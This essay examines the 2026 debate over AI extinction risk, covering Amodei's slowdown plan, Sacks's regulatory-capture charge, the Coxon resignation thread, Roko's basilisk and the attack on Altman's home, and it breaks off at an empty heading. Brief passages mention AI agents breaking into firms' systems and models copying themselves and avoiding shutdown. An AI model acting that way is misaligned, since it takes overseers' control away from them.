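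On 12 September 2026, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation began to make headlines, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for three measures short of a halt, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. Sam Altman agreed within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right."

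In a post that The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces at length, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, arguing that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they had good commercial reasons to do it, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits and because customers want reliable products. Slowing down would also earn them goodwill for the next conversation about regulation, he said, but if they did not do it, everyone would know that the talk of a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

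At the end of September, the labs signed a voluntary accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as relying largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei called for binding federal law, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Sacks again replied that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture.

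By then both companies had partly done what Sacks suggested. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Sacks could fairly answer that six weeks is short, and Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule. But the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had also disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

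The companies want a law as well because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not, which is why OpenAI wants common standards. This is a standard argument for regulation, and it would make sense whether the labs were frightened or only wanted to make sure their competitors slowed down too.

### Who would gain from Amodei's plan?

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the terms of the November plan. The table also lists who would probably pay for each term and who might gain from it.

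| Term | Who would pay | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers only frontier companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others | Smaller companies, until they reach the frontier |
| Government agencies or licensed firms test models, and evaluators work inside each lab | All frontier companies, especially newcomers with less money | Evaluators, and established labs if the cost deters newcomers |
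| Labs wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build the next | The company with the strongest new model | Rivals close behind it, and foreign labs |
| Regulators can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Whichever company reaches a threshold first | Companies further behind |
| Companies stay liable for harm, and states can pass stricter laws | Frontier companies | People whom AI harms |
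| The United States tightens controls on chip exports to China | Chipmakers and Chinese labs | American labs |

In November, Sacks mainly objected that large labs can absorb fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the "long tail" of small, customised models that businesses use. The exemption for smaller companies answers much of this, but it doesn't help a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier, which would pay for the same tests and delays as Anthropic with far less money. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, as telling readers that such rules would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei said a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

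The waiting period is harder to judge. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days could use up most of a lead. If the wait applied only to models better than any before them, rivals could catch up while the leader waited. If it applied to every company's own large advances, they would all wait, and today's leaders would keep their lead while spending less. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* noted for investors that a slowdown could save Anthropic billions in training costs or let its rivals close the gap. In September, Sacks used the word "cartel", the usual term for companies that agree among themselves to compete less.

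His objection to the evaluators is more specific. In the full post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said that METR, a leading evaluator of AI models, was "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) extends the charge to nearly the whole AI safety field, and claims that Amodei's associates would end up controlling all AI development in the United States. That wildly exaggerates a plan under which government agencies would do the testing or license others to do it. But the ties are real and close. A law could address them by barring evaluators from taking money from a lab's founders or investors, which would do Anthropic little harm if its motives are what it says they are.

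Some people who fear extinction worry instead that the rules would be too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that the tests would have little force and that a company could easily game its risk reports. He says Anthropic has already shown that it will submit one document to satisfy SB 53 and keep another "for real". Weak rules would not shut out many start-ups, but they might reassure the public without making anyone safer.

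On balance, the plan contains things that a company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to request. Such a company would normally want protection from lawsuits and one federal law to replace stricter state ones. Amodei publicly opposes that protection and most of the replacement of state laws. The export controls and the costs for newcomers would help Anthropic, but Congress had passed none of the plan by early December, so no capture has happened yet. The government's most forceful step in 2026 went against Anthropic. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend access to its newest models for some weeks.

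Sacks has interests too. In 2025, tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reported that his firm, Craft Ventures, said it had sold most of its AI holdings. The article also reported that the firm had joined a $22 million investment in an AI start-up that July. The start-up's announcement mentioned Sacks's White House job. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests has the same reason to discount Sacks's reassurances.

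### Distraction from present harms

On the left, the more common complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention that present harms deserve. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in *Prospect*, argues that society has let the AI industry set the terms of debate, and that reporters assume the people who build a technology know best what it will do to the world. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Their point about expertise is good, and it fits Herbert Lin's complaint that few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Ball's history supports his thesis less well, because he traces the warnings to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and neither was selling AI.

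Branko Marcetic supports the complaint with examples in his Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off before officials found the mistake. Marcetic also blames misplaced trust in an AI targeting tool for a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. In both cases the danger came from people relying on a system that was worse than they thought.

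These harms are serious, whether or not talk of extinction makes them worse. Marcus says it has, but the press has covered both subjects. CNN broke the story of the Chinese ship on 18 September, at the height of the argument over Coxon's resignation, and Marcetic's other sources include *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles from the same fortnight. Amodei has also publicised the threat to jobs, which would be a strange thing for a company head to do if he wanted to distract people from it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recalls that when Sacks first accused him of chasing headlines, in May 2025, one of Sacks's examples was a prediction that half of white-collar jobs could disappear.

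Congress can take up fewer issues than newspapers can. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but point out that such rules would do nothing about corporate surveillance or the market power of the firms that supply AI's data and computing. If Congress passed one AI law and considered the job done, that would support the charge that talk of extinction distracts from other problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart suggest a new expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data protection, which would reduce the need to choose among them.

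### Did the movement speed up what it fears?

Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the Palladium essay on the doomers' "failed strategy", argues that they inspired clever and wealthy people to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and would be supremely powerful.

In Landau-Taylor's account, Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic, which took $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head was a leading donor to the same movement. The movement's conferences also helped the labs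 recruit from 2015 to 2022. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked the head of MIRI at the time whether the campaign might backfire like this, and that the man thought it entirely plausible.

This suggests that talk of doom did work as advertising, though it won over founders, donors and researchers rather than customers. It also counts against the charge that the belief is a pretext, because the belief came first and the companies grew out of it. It is less certain how much the movement accelerated AI. Google and others were already spending heavily on the same methods, and somebody would probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky, though perhaps some years later.

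Landau-Taylor predicts that lobbying governments will backfire in the same way. He says a government that comes to see AI as the key to the future will develop it for the military rather than stop it. He also thinks that advocates of a slowdown cannot explain why more time would help, since American institutions are getting worse. Many of them do explain it, arguing that alignment research accumulates even if governments do not improve. Amodei relied on this argument in his September essay, but he did not address the prediction about the military, and he cited rivalry with China as a reason not to stop altogether.

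### What motives can tell us

Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Whether training gives AI systems dangerous goals depends on the systems, and who makes an argument about it doesn't affect how good the argument is.

Motives matter more when people can't check a claim for themselves. Sacks conceded in September that he could not see what Amodei and Altman saw in their laboratories. When a lab says an unreleased model frightens its own staff, outsiders can check very little, so it is reasonable to ask what the lab gains by saying so. Independent access would reduce the need to ask, but the labs still control much of that access. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn, and Tech Trenches reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

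The most useful evidence of motive is a gap between what a company says in public and what it does in private. There is one good example, a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and that leaked in October 2026. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise the part about state law, and six weeks after the leak Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further.

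The draft is a good reason to read Anthropic's bills more closely than its essays. It only partly fits the capture theory, because a company using fear to crush small rivals would have asked for heavy rules, and Anthropic privately asked for light ones. It may have wanted one undemanding federal law instead of fifty state laws, or it may have thought Congress would pass nothing stronger.

If private messages showed executives warning of extinction in public and laughing about it among themselves, the pretext charge would be true of those executives. Critics would still have to answer the argument that AI could end humanity, which Yudkowsky was making before those executives' companies existed.

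## How the argument is conducted online

Yudkowsky first made his case on mailing lists and blogs, and people still argue about it mostly online. What they say depends a good deal on where they say it. A post full of estimates can do well on a specialist forum but get little attention on X, where a single frightening sentence may reach millions. In September 2026, an opinion that had long been common on the forums spread to X, where many people saw it for the first time.

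### What each venue rewards

LessWrong and the EA Forum have similar rules and many of the same members. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Readers on both sites vote on posts, and the votes of well-regarded members count for more. Since 2022 LessWrong has also let readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a well-argued comment even if they think it is wrong. Writers often begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and how much work they did. They give probabilities and say what would change their minds. Soares followed this custom when he gave his own probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises.

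These habits make disagreements precise, but they also make it hard for outsiders to take part. Regular members share a vocabulary and usually assume that the subject is serious. Sceptics do get a hearing, as Arepo did with the attack on instrumental convergence, but they have to learn the vocabulary first.

A post on X usually has to make its point in a line or two. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) collected 1.4 million posts about AI from verified accounts, from when the site was still called Twitter. The posts averaged 24 words, which is enough for a claim or a label such as "doomer", but seldom for the reasons behind it. X's software shows a post to more people if it attracts attention early, so the first minutes matter a great deal.

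Writers on Substack have room to explain their reasons, but they tend to organise them around a named opponent. Alexander wrote to Pinker, Marcus answered Anderson Cooper, and Zvi goes through Amodei's essays one at a time. A quarrel with somebody famous brings in readers, and many of these writers live on subscriptions. The opponent can reply at length, but a dispute about AI easily becomes one about the opponent, such as whether Pinker is a good forecaster.

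### The post that LessWrong deleted

LessWrong's best-known departure from open argument began in July 2010, when a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. Such an AI might want to have been built as early as possible, because people would die each day it was delayed. It could not change the past, but if people in 2010 could predict that it would punish those who held back, they would have a reason to help. The AI might therefore follow a policy of punishing those who did not, to make the prediction correct. It would have no reason to punish anyone who had never heard of the threat, because the threat could not have influenced them. On this reasoning, reading the post put a reader in danger. People later called the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile whose glance kills.

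Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for about five years. He treated it as a possible *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. He later said that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct, but that it resembled a class of ideas that could not benefit the people who read them and might do harm if somebody got one right. Roko had also mentioned that the idea gave somebody at Yudkowsky's institute terrible nightmares.

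The deletion made the argument famous. Critics copied the text to other sites, and many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's members believed it. In 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Four years later, gossip columns reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had met through a joke about it. The argument is obviously flawed, because once the AI exists, punishing people takes effort and cannot make it exist any sooner. The AI also has no reason to threaten people who ignore the threat.

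This was a very small act of censorship, since the man who removed the post had founded the website. Still, it is a clear case of somebody suppressing writing because of fears about AI, and it backfired. It is a poor guide to whether secrecy can work for more dangerous material, such as a model's parameters, which nobody can reconstruct from a rumour the way anybody can retell Roko's argument in a paragraph.

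### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of the thread. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reversing the usual accusation about motives, he said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private.

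Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon had not called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried about what it would do as the race tightened. He made that qualification in an interview after the thread had spread.

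The posts drew more than 100 million views overnight and, by Axios's count that week, over 110 million. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million by 13 September. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and also resigned over safety. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people read the thread, but the comparison with Leike still shows how unusual its reach was.

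Evan Hubinger's reply the next day made the story much bigger. Coxon had left Anthropic after only four months, while Hubinger led its alignment science team and was staying. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como “operación psicológica”* (2026) reported that several colleagues joined in. Anna Wang, who works on safety at Anthropic, said many people there wanted to slow down. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, said that concern about extinction grew with seniority.

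Many readers took all this for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The British computer scientist Wendy Hall, who has advised the United Nations on AI, suggested that companies might use such statements for marketing. But in the same remarks, reported in TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*, she urged investors not to invest in a company with values like these. Her reaction suggests that the strategy would have worked badly, since investors are unlikely to be attracted by hearing that the company has no plan.

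Other critics attacked Coxon himself. Musk said on the Wednesday night that the affair looked like a setup, and doubted that a nearly unused new account had ever drawn so many views. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, called the posts and the reactions "choreographed". Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing *Forbes*, that neither man offered evidence. Coxon replied to Musk with a selfie, saying that he was real, that he meant what he wrote, and that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if Musk had not fired them.

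Parker Thayer, of the conservative Capital Research Center, produced the most detailed version of the charge. He found that AI doomers' accounts had spread the thread in its first minutes, and that some of the same donors had backed safety groups and Anthropic. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) identifies the donors as Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who both fund work on AI risk and have invested in Anthropic. Thayer concluded that the thread was the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion".

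Some of this is true. Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread with a friend and asked other people to repost it so that it would spread. People who want an audience do that, and it isn't evidence that he was paid or lying. The financial theory fits the facts less well. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he had little reason to stage a stunt to raise their value. He did keep shares in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI in the thread too. Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose their investment in AI if regulation destroyed the industry.

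By the end of the week the story had spread well beyond X. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke in Parliament of risks to national security. NBC interviewed Joe Benton and Josh Engels, two safety researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the evaluator METR. Benton had not resigned in protest and said Anthropic had treated him well, but he worried that whatever the companies tell the public about these risks is disclosed voluntarily. The programme also featured Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, who agreed that the companies had been reckless but did not agree that this pointed to a risk of extinction.

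Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published his first call for a slowdown on 12 September. Musk, who had suspected a setup on 9 September, also changed his mind. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes him telling a podcast on 14 September that when so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". He gave no new evidence about Coxon in that remark.

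### Why 10% sounded like an alarm

Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, describes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger made a starker prediction, that an AI which believed it could kill us would simply do so. The video attracted little notice on an online forum. He was three years out of university and worked for an obscure nonprofit. His 2026 post drew tens of millions of views. By then he worked at a company worth perhaps a trillion dollars or more, and AI agents had broken into other firms' systems.

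On LessWrong, a 10% estimate is moderate. MIRI's figure is above 90%, and many researchers with no connection to the forum would agree with Hubinger's estimate. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Forum members read such numbers as provisional. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Someone who gives a 10% estimate expects others to answer with 3% or 40% and explain why.

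Outside those circles, people mostly hear percentages of this kind from doctors, engineers and weather forecasters, who base them on long records. Axios extended its comparison with boarding a plane by likening Hubinger to a Boeing head of safety who admits before take-off that the company does not know how to make its next aircraft safe. Hubinger's job made the number sound like a measurement, and his tone didn't help. He had written "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" in a tone that Ough called chirpy and that people use with colleagues who already know the argument.

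Big Technology objected that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. That is a reasonable warning about the estimate's precision, since Hubinger had not calculated it. The public still understood the basic claim. If he would bet at those odds, alarm is a sensible response, and the people who had stopped finding the claim alarming had spent years on the forums.

Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs an AI start-up, told the *Post* that the same predictions had circulated for years, but that this time the public was increasingly anxious about AI. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the safety movement had earned some attention by being right about how fast the technology would advance. He added that being right about recent trends does not make its more speculative predictions true.

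### What studies of the debate have found

Big Technology also complained that only two opinions were getting through in September: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that saying so is marketing. Researchers had already studied how public argument about AI settles into a few fixed positions, though their material is older.

Anthis and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and the Twitter posts from 2018 to April 2023. They also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, whom they found through LinkedIn. To sort the texts by topic, they represented each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words used in similar contexts are close together. Software then searched for a set of points from which it could approximately reconstruct all the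 others, and the words nearest each of these points indicated a topic. The researchers asked their interviewees what they thought of the topics.

One interview study found that people argue about AI along three main lines: whether developers design it from the top down or let abilities emerge as they add computing power, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and what to do about it, above all whether to slow down or speed up. Interviewees leaned on ready-made positions because they were struggling to keep up with the news, talk to people outside their field, decide who is responsible for harm and weigh competing goals. The study suggests that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames.

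That is a plausible account of how readers came to see Hubinger's post as either a confession or an advertisement. However, the Twitter data stop on 20 April 2023, more than a month before the Statement on AI Risk, so they contain little of the current public argument about extinction. The interviewees were AI professionals with an average of nine years in the field, and only one researcher coded the interviews.

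In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) studied the dispute over doom directly, but on a much smaller scale. They read one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They compared the texts' views on the future, society and its values, the role of technology, and how much people can still change. In their reading, MIRI puts survival first and wants strict limits with international coordination. Andreessen treats growth as the source of everything good and dismisses his critics as Luddites or communists. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

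Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives present the course of technology as already settled, which leaves governments with only extreme options. Their own account gives reason to doubt this. DAIR, as they describe it, does not imagine AI as inevitable, and MIRI could hardly campaign for a worldwide halt if it thought nobody could stop. MIRI is fatalistic only about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. The finding that the debate consists of extremes also partly reflects their choice of three manifestos, which were unlikely to offer a balanced view of the risks. Gilardi and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues summarise, studied AI news instead and proposed four narratives, including a balanced one.

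### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The harshest accusation against doomers is that their language gets people hurt. This accusation gained force on 10 April 2026, five months before Coxon's posts, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about four in the morning and set fire to a gate. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, had travelled there to kill Altman. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, though nobody was hurt in either incident.

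Police found kerosene on Daniel Moreno-Gama, along with a three-part document that Thubron describes in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*. The first part, "Your Last Warning", called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The second concerned "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman. According to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026), he had also written on Substack that AI might cause human extinction.

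These writings leave little doubt about what he feared, but it is less clear how far that fear explains the attack. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). IBTimes UK's *The AI 'Last Warning' Manifesto* quotes his parents as saying that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. These accounts can all be true, since a person losing touch with reality may still make plans and may draw his fears from a public debate.

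Some writers count two attacks, because two days later a passenger in a car appeared to fire a shot at the house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun and then released them. The reports give no motive, so the episode isn't evidence about doomers.

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, drew the connection within a week. He told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas of this kind have consequences. He blamed doomers, who he said have a very dark view of humanity, and said the industry needed to explain better why AI will be good for people. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* answered that the industry's own leaders had been giving similar warnings for years. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world",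 and in 2023 he signed the Statement on AI Risk. Altman was more generous than Lehane, writing in a post after the attack that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

Lehane was asking people to moderate their language, not asking the state to restrict it. The only information officials are known to have withheld was the suspect's own document. San Francisco's district attorney refused to publish it in full, arguing that this would give the suspect a platform and help him cause harm.

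Safety groups condemned the attack at once. About two years earlier, Moreno-Gama had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models, and he had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI banned him after the news broke and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI, a separate protest group, denied any involvement.

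Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accepts that these statements were sincere but argues that they miss the point. It questions why a consistent utilitarian who saw extinction as a real prospect would stop at petitions once petitions had failed. This is the consequence version of the charge about restricting knowledge, with murder in place of censorship, and it has the same weakness, which is that high stakes can justify an act only if the act would lower the risk. Killing one chief executive would not lower it, because his company would appoint another, its rivals would carry on, and the public would turn against everyone who had given the same warnings.

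That reply is sound, but it depends on a prediction, and a desperate or unwell person may predict something different. A flat prohibition like PauseAI's is safer because it does not depend on anyone's predictions. Yudkowsky also distinguishes lawful force by states from violence by individuals, although he thinks the danger from AI is about as great as it could be.

This sort of anger also has sources other than fear of extinction. One reader who commented on Dossier's article claimed to "COMPLETELY understand" the perspective of the attackers who threw firebombs. The reader's grievances were surveillance, digital IDs and the government's conduct during the pandemic.

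## What the two sides disagree about, and what the evidence shows

Each side tends to attribute the other's views to motives or temperament. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, instead examined the reasons people give. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which often last two or three hours, to identify where the arguments of optimists and pessimists diverge. Their revised version of September 2026 covers nearly 500 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

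### Where podcast guests part ways

Language models did nearly all the reading. They summarised what each guest said about AI, left out Fridman's side of the conversation, and turned the summary into arguments, each with premises and a conclusion. They also added premises that a guest seemed to take for granted. Each premise then got one of five labels: a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about what causes what, a value judgement or a definition. At most stages two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and decided.

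On extinction and similar risks, this produced 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as conclusions that one speaker could not consistently hold together. The models then looked for the premises that clashed. They labelled a clash a "root" if settling an earlier clash would not have removed it.

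| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The two columns differ because guests are more likely to clash over some kinds of premise than others. Two-thirds of the roots of their disagreements concern causes or forecasts, and they clash over facts only half as often as one would expect from how many facts they cite. Truong and colleagues sum up the dispute as design against emergence, in which optimists think AI's makers can anticipate and control what it does, while pessimists think it will develop abilities and fail in ways that no one foresaw.

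Their main example contrasts Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as nearly certain that AGI will eventually destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine, because it would require writing the most complex software in history without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more.

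The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy and traced them to three underlying differences. LeCun forecasts that AI will improve gradually, with systems as smart as a cat coming first, so engineers can add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and work with malicious people. LeCun also thinks that people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies to both arguments that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

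Truong and colleagues point out that Yampolskiy and LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable, and infer that their values do not clash. That inference seems too quick. Yampolskiy wants a permanent guarantee of safety, while LeCun wants the sort of safety that people accept in a jet engine, so LeCun could agree that no guarantee is possible and still think the risk worth taking. Their argument depends on how safe a technology must be before anyone builds it, which is partly a question of values, although neither man had to raise that question.

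The labels are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. In an earlier version of the study, the models found one root of disagreement in this same pair of interviews, whether anyone can control advanced AI, and labelled it a disagreement about facts. That label was odd, because nobody can observe today whether people could control a superintelligence. The revised version lists three roots, with a forecast first. The broad finding about causes and forecasts survived the revision, but the finding that definitions were also a common source of disagreement about extinction did not.

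Two human reviewers checked the extracted arguments against their own reading. In an early round, they found premises that the models had altered. In a later round, they found one conclusion missing and nothing invented. The choice of guests is a bigger limitation, because one host chose them all and many of them build or study technology for a living. The study is also limited to people's views on whether AI threatens humanity, and people who agree about that may still differ over how much liberty they would give up to reduce the threat.

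This may be why the charge that talk of doom restricts knowledge hardly appears in the interviews. The researchers' catalogue of arguments attributes it to one unnamed speaker, who says that doomers invent mechanisms without evidence, that their talk resembles a new religion, and that it does harm when it controls regulation and restricts knowledge. The closest match is the chemist Lee Cronin, who elsewhere in the study disputes with Nick Bostrom whether anyone can validly put a probability on such risks. In a separate entry, four speakers say that fear of doom obstructs progress or draws attention away from more concrete harms. So at most five guests made anything like the charge, and only one made it directly. It would probably come up more often in interviews about legislation.

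### An attempt to change minds

If the two sides differ over causes and forecasts, discussion and evidence should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, tested this in April and May 2023. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group were specialists in AI risk, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

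Weeks of work barely changed either side's views. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the disagreement was whether an evaluator would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their own estimates, the answer would be expected to close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

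The researchers considered several explanations. The participants seemed to understand each other's arguments well enough, and they did not differ much about the next few years, though they differed more about the rest of the century. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the results in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a study of the limits of this method. Koçak and colleagues cite the results as independent support for their own finding about values.

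The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, stressed that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. For a wider set of bad outcomes over that period, including extinction and a collapse in population or well-being, the median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Many of the sceptics thought AI could be dangerous, but expected the world to change slowly and people to have time to respond.

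Their low figure for this century therefore depends heavily on the pace of progress, which has since been much faster than most of them expected. The experiment had only 22 participants, all recruited because they already disagreed, so it provides little evidence of how common either view is, but it does suggest that argument alone will not resolve the dispute.

### What AI researchers think

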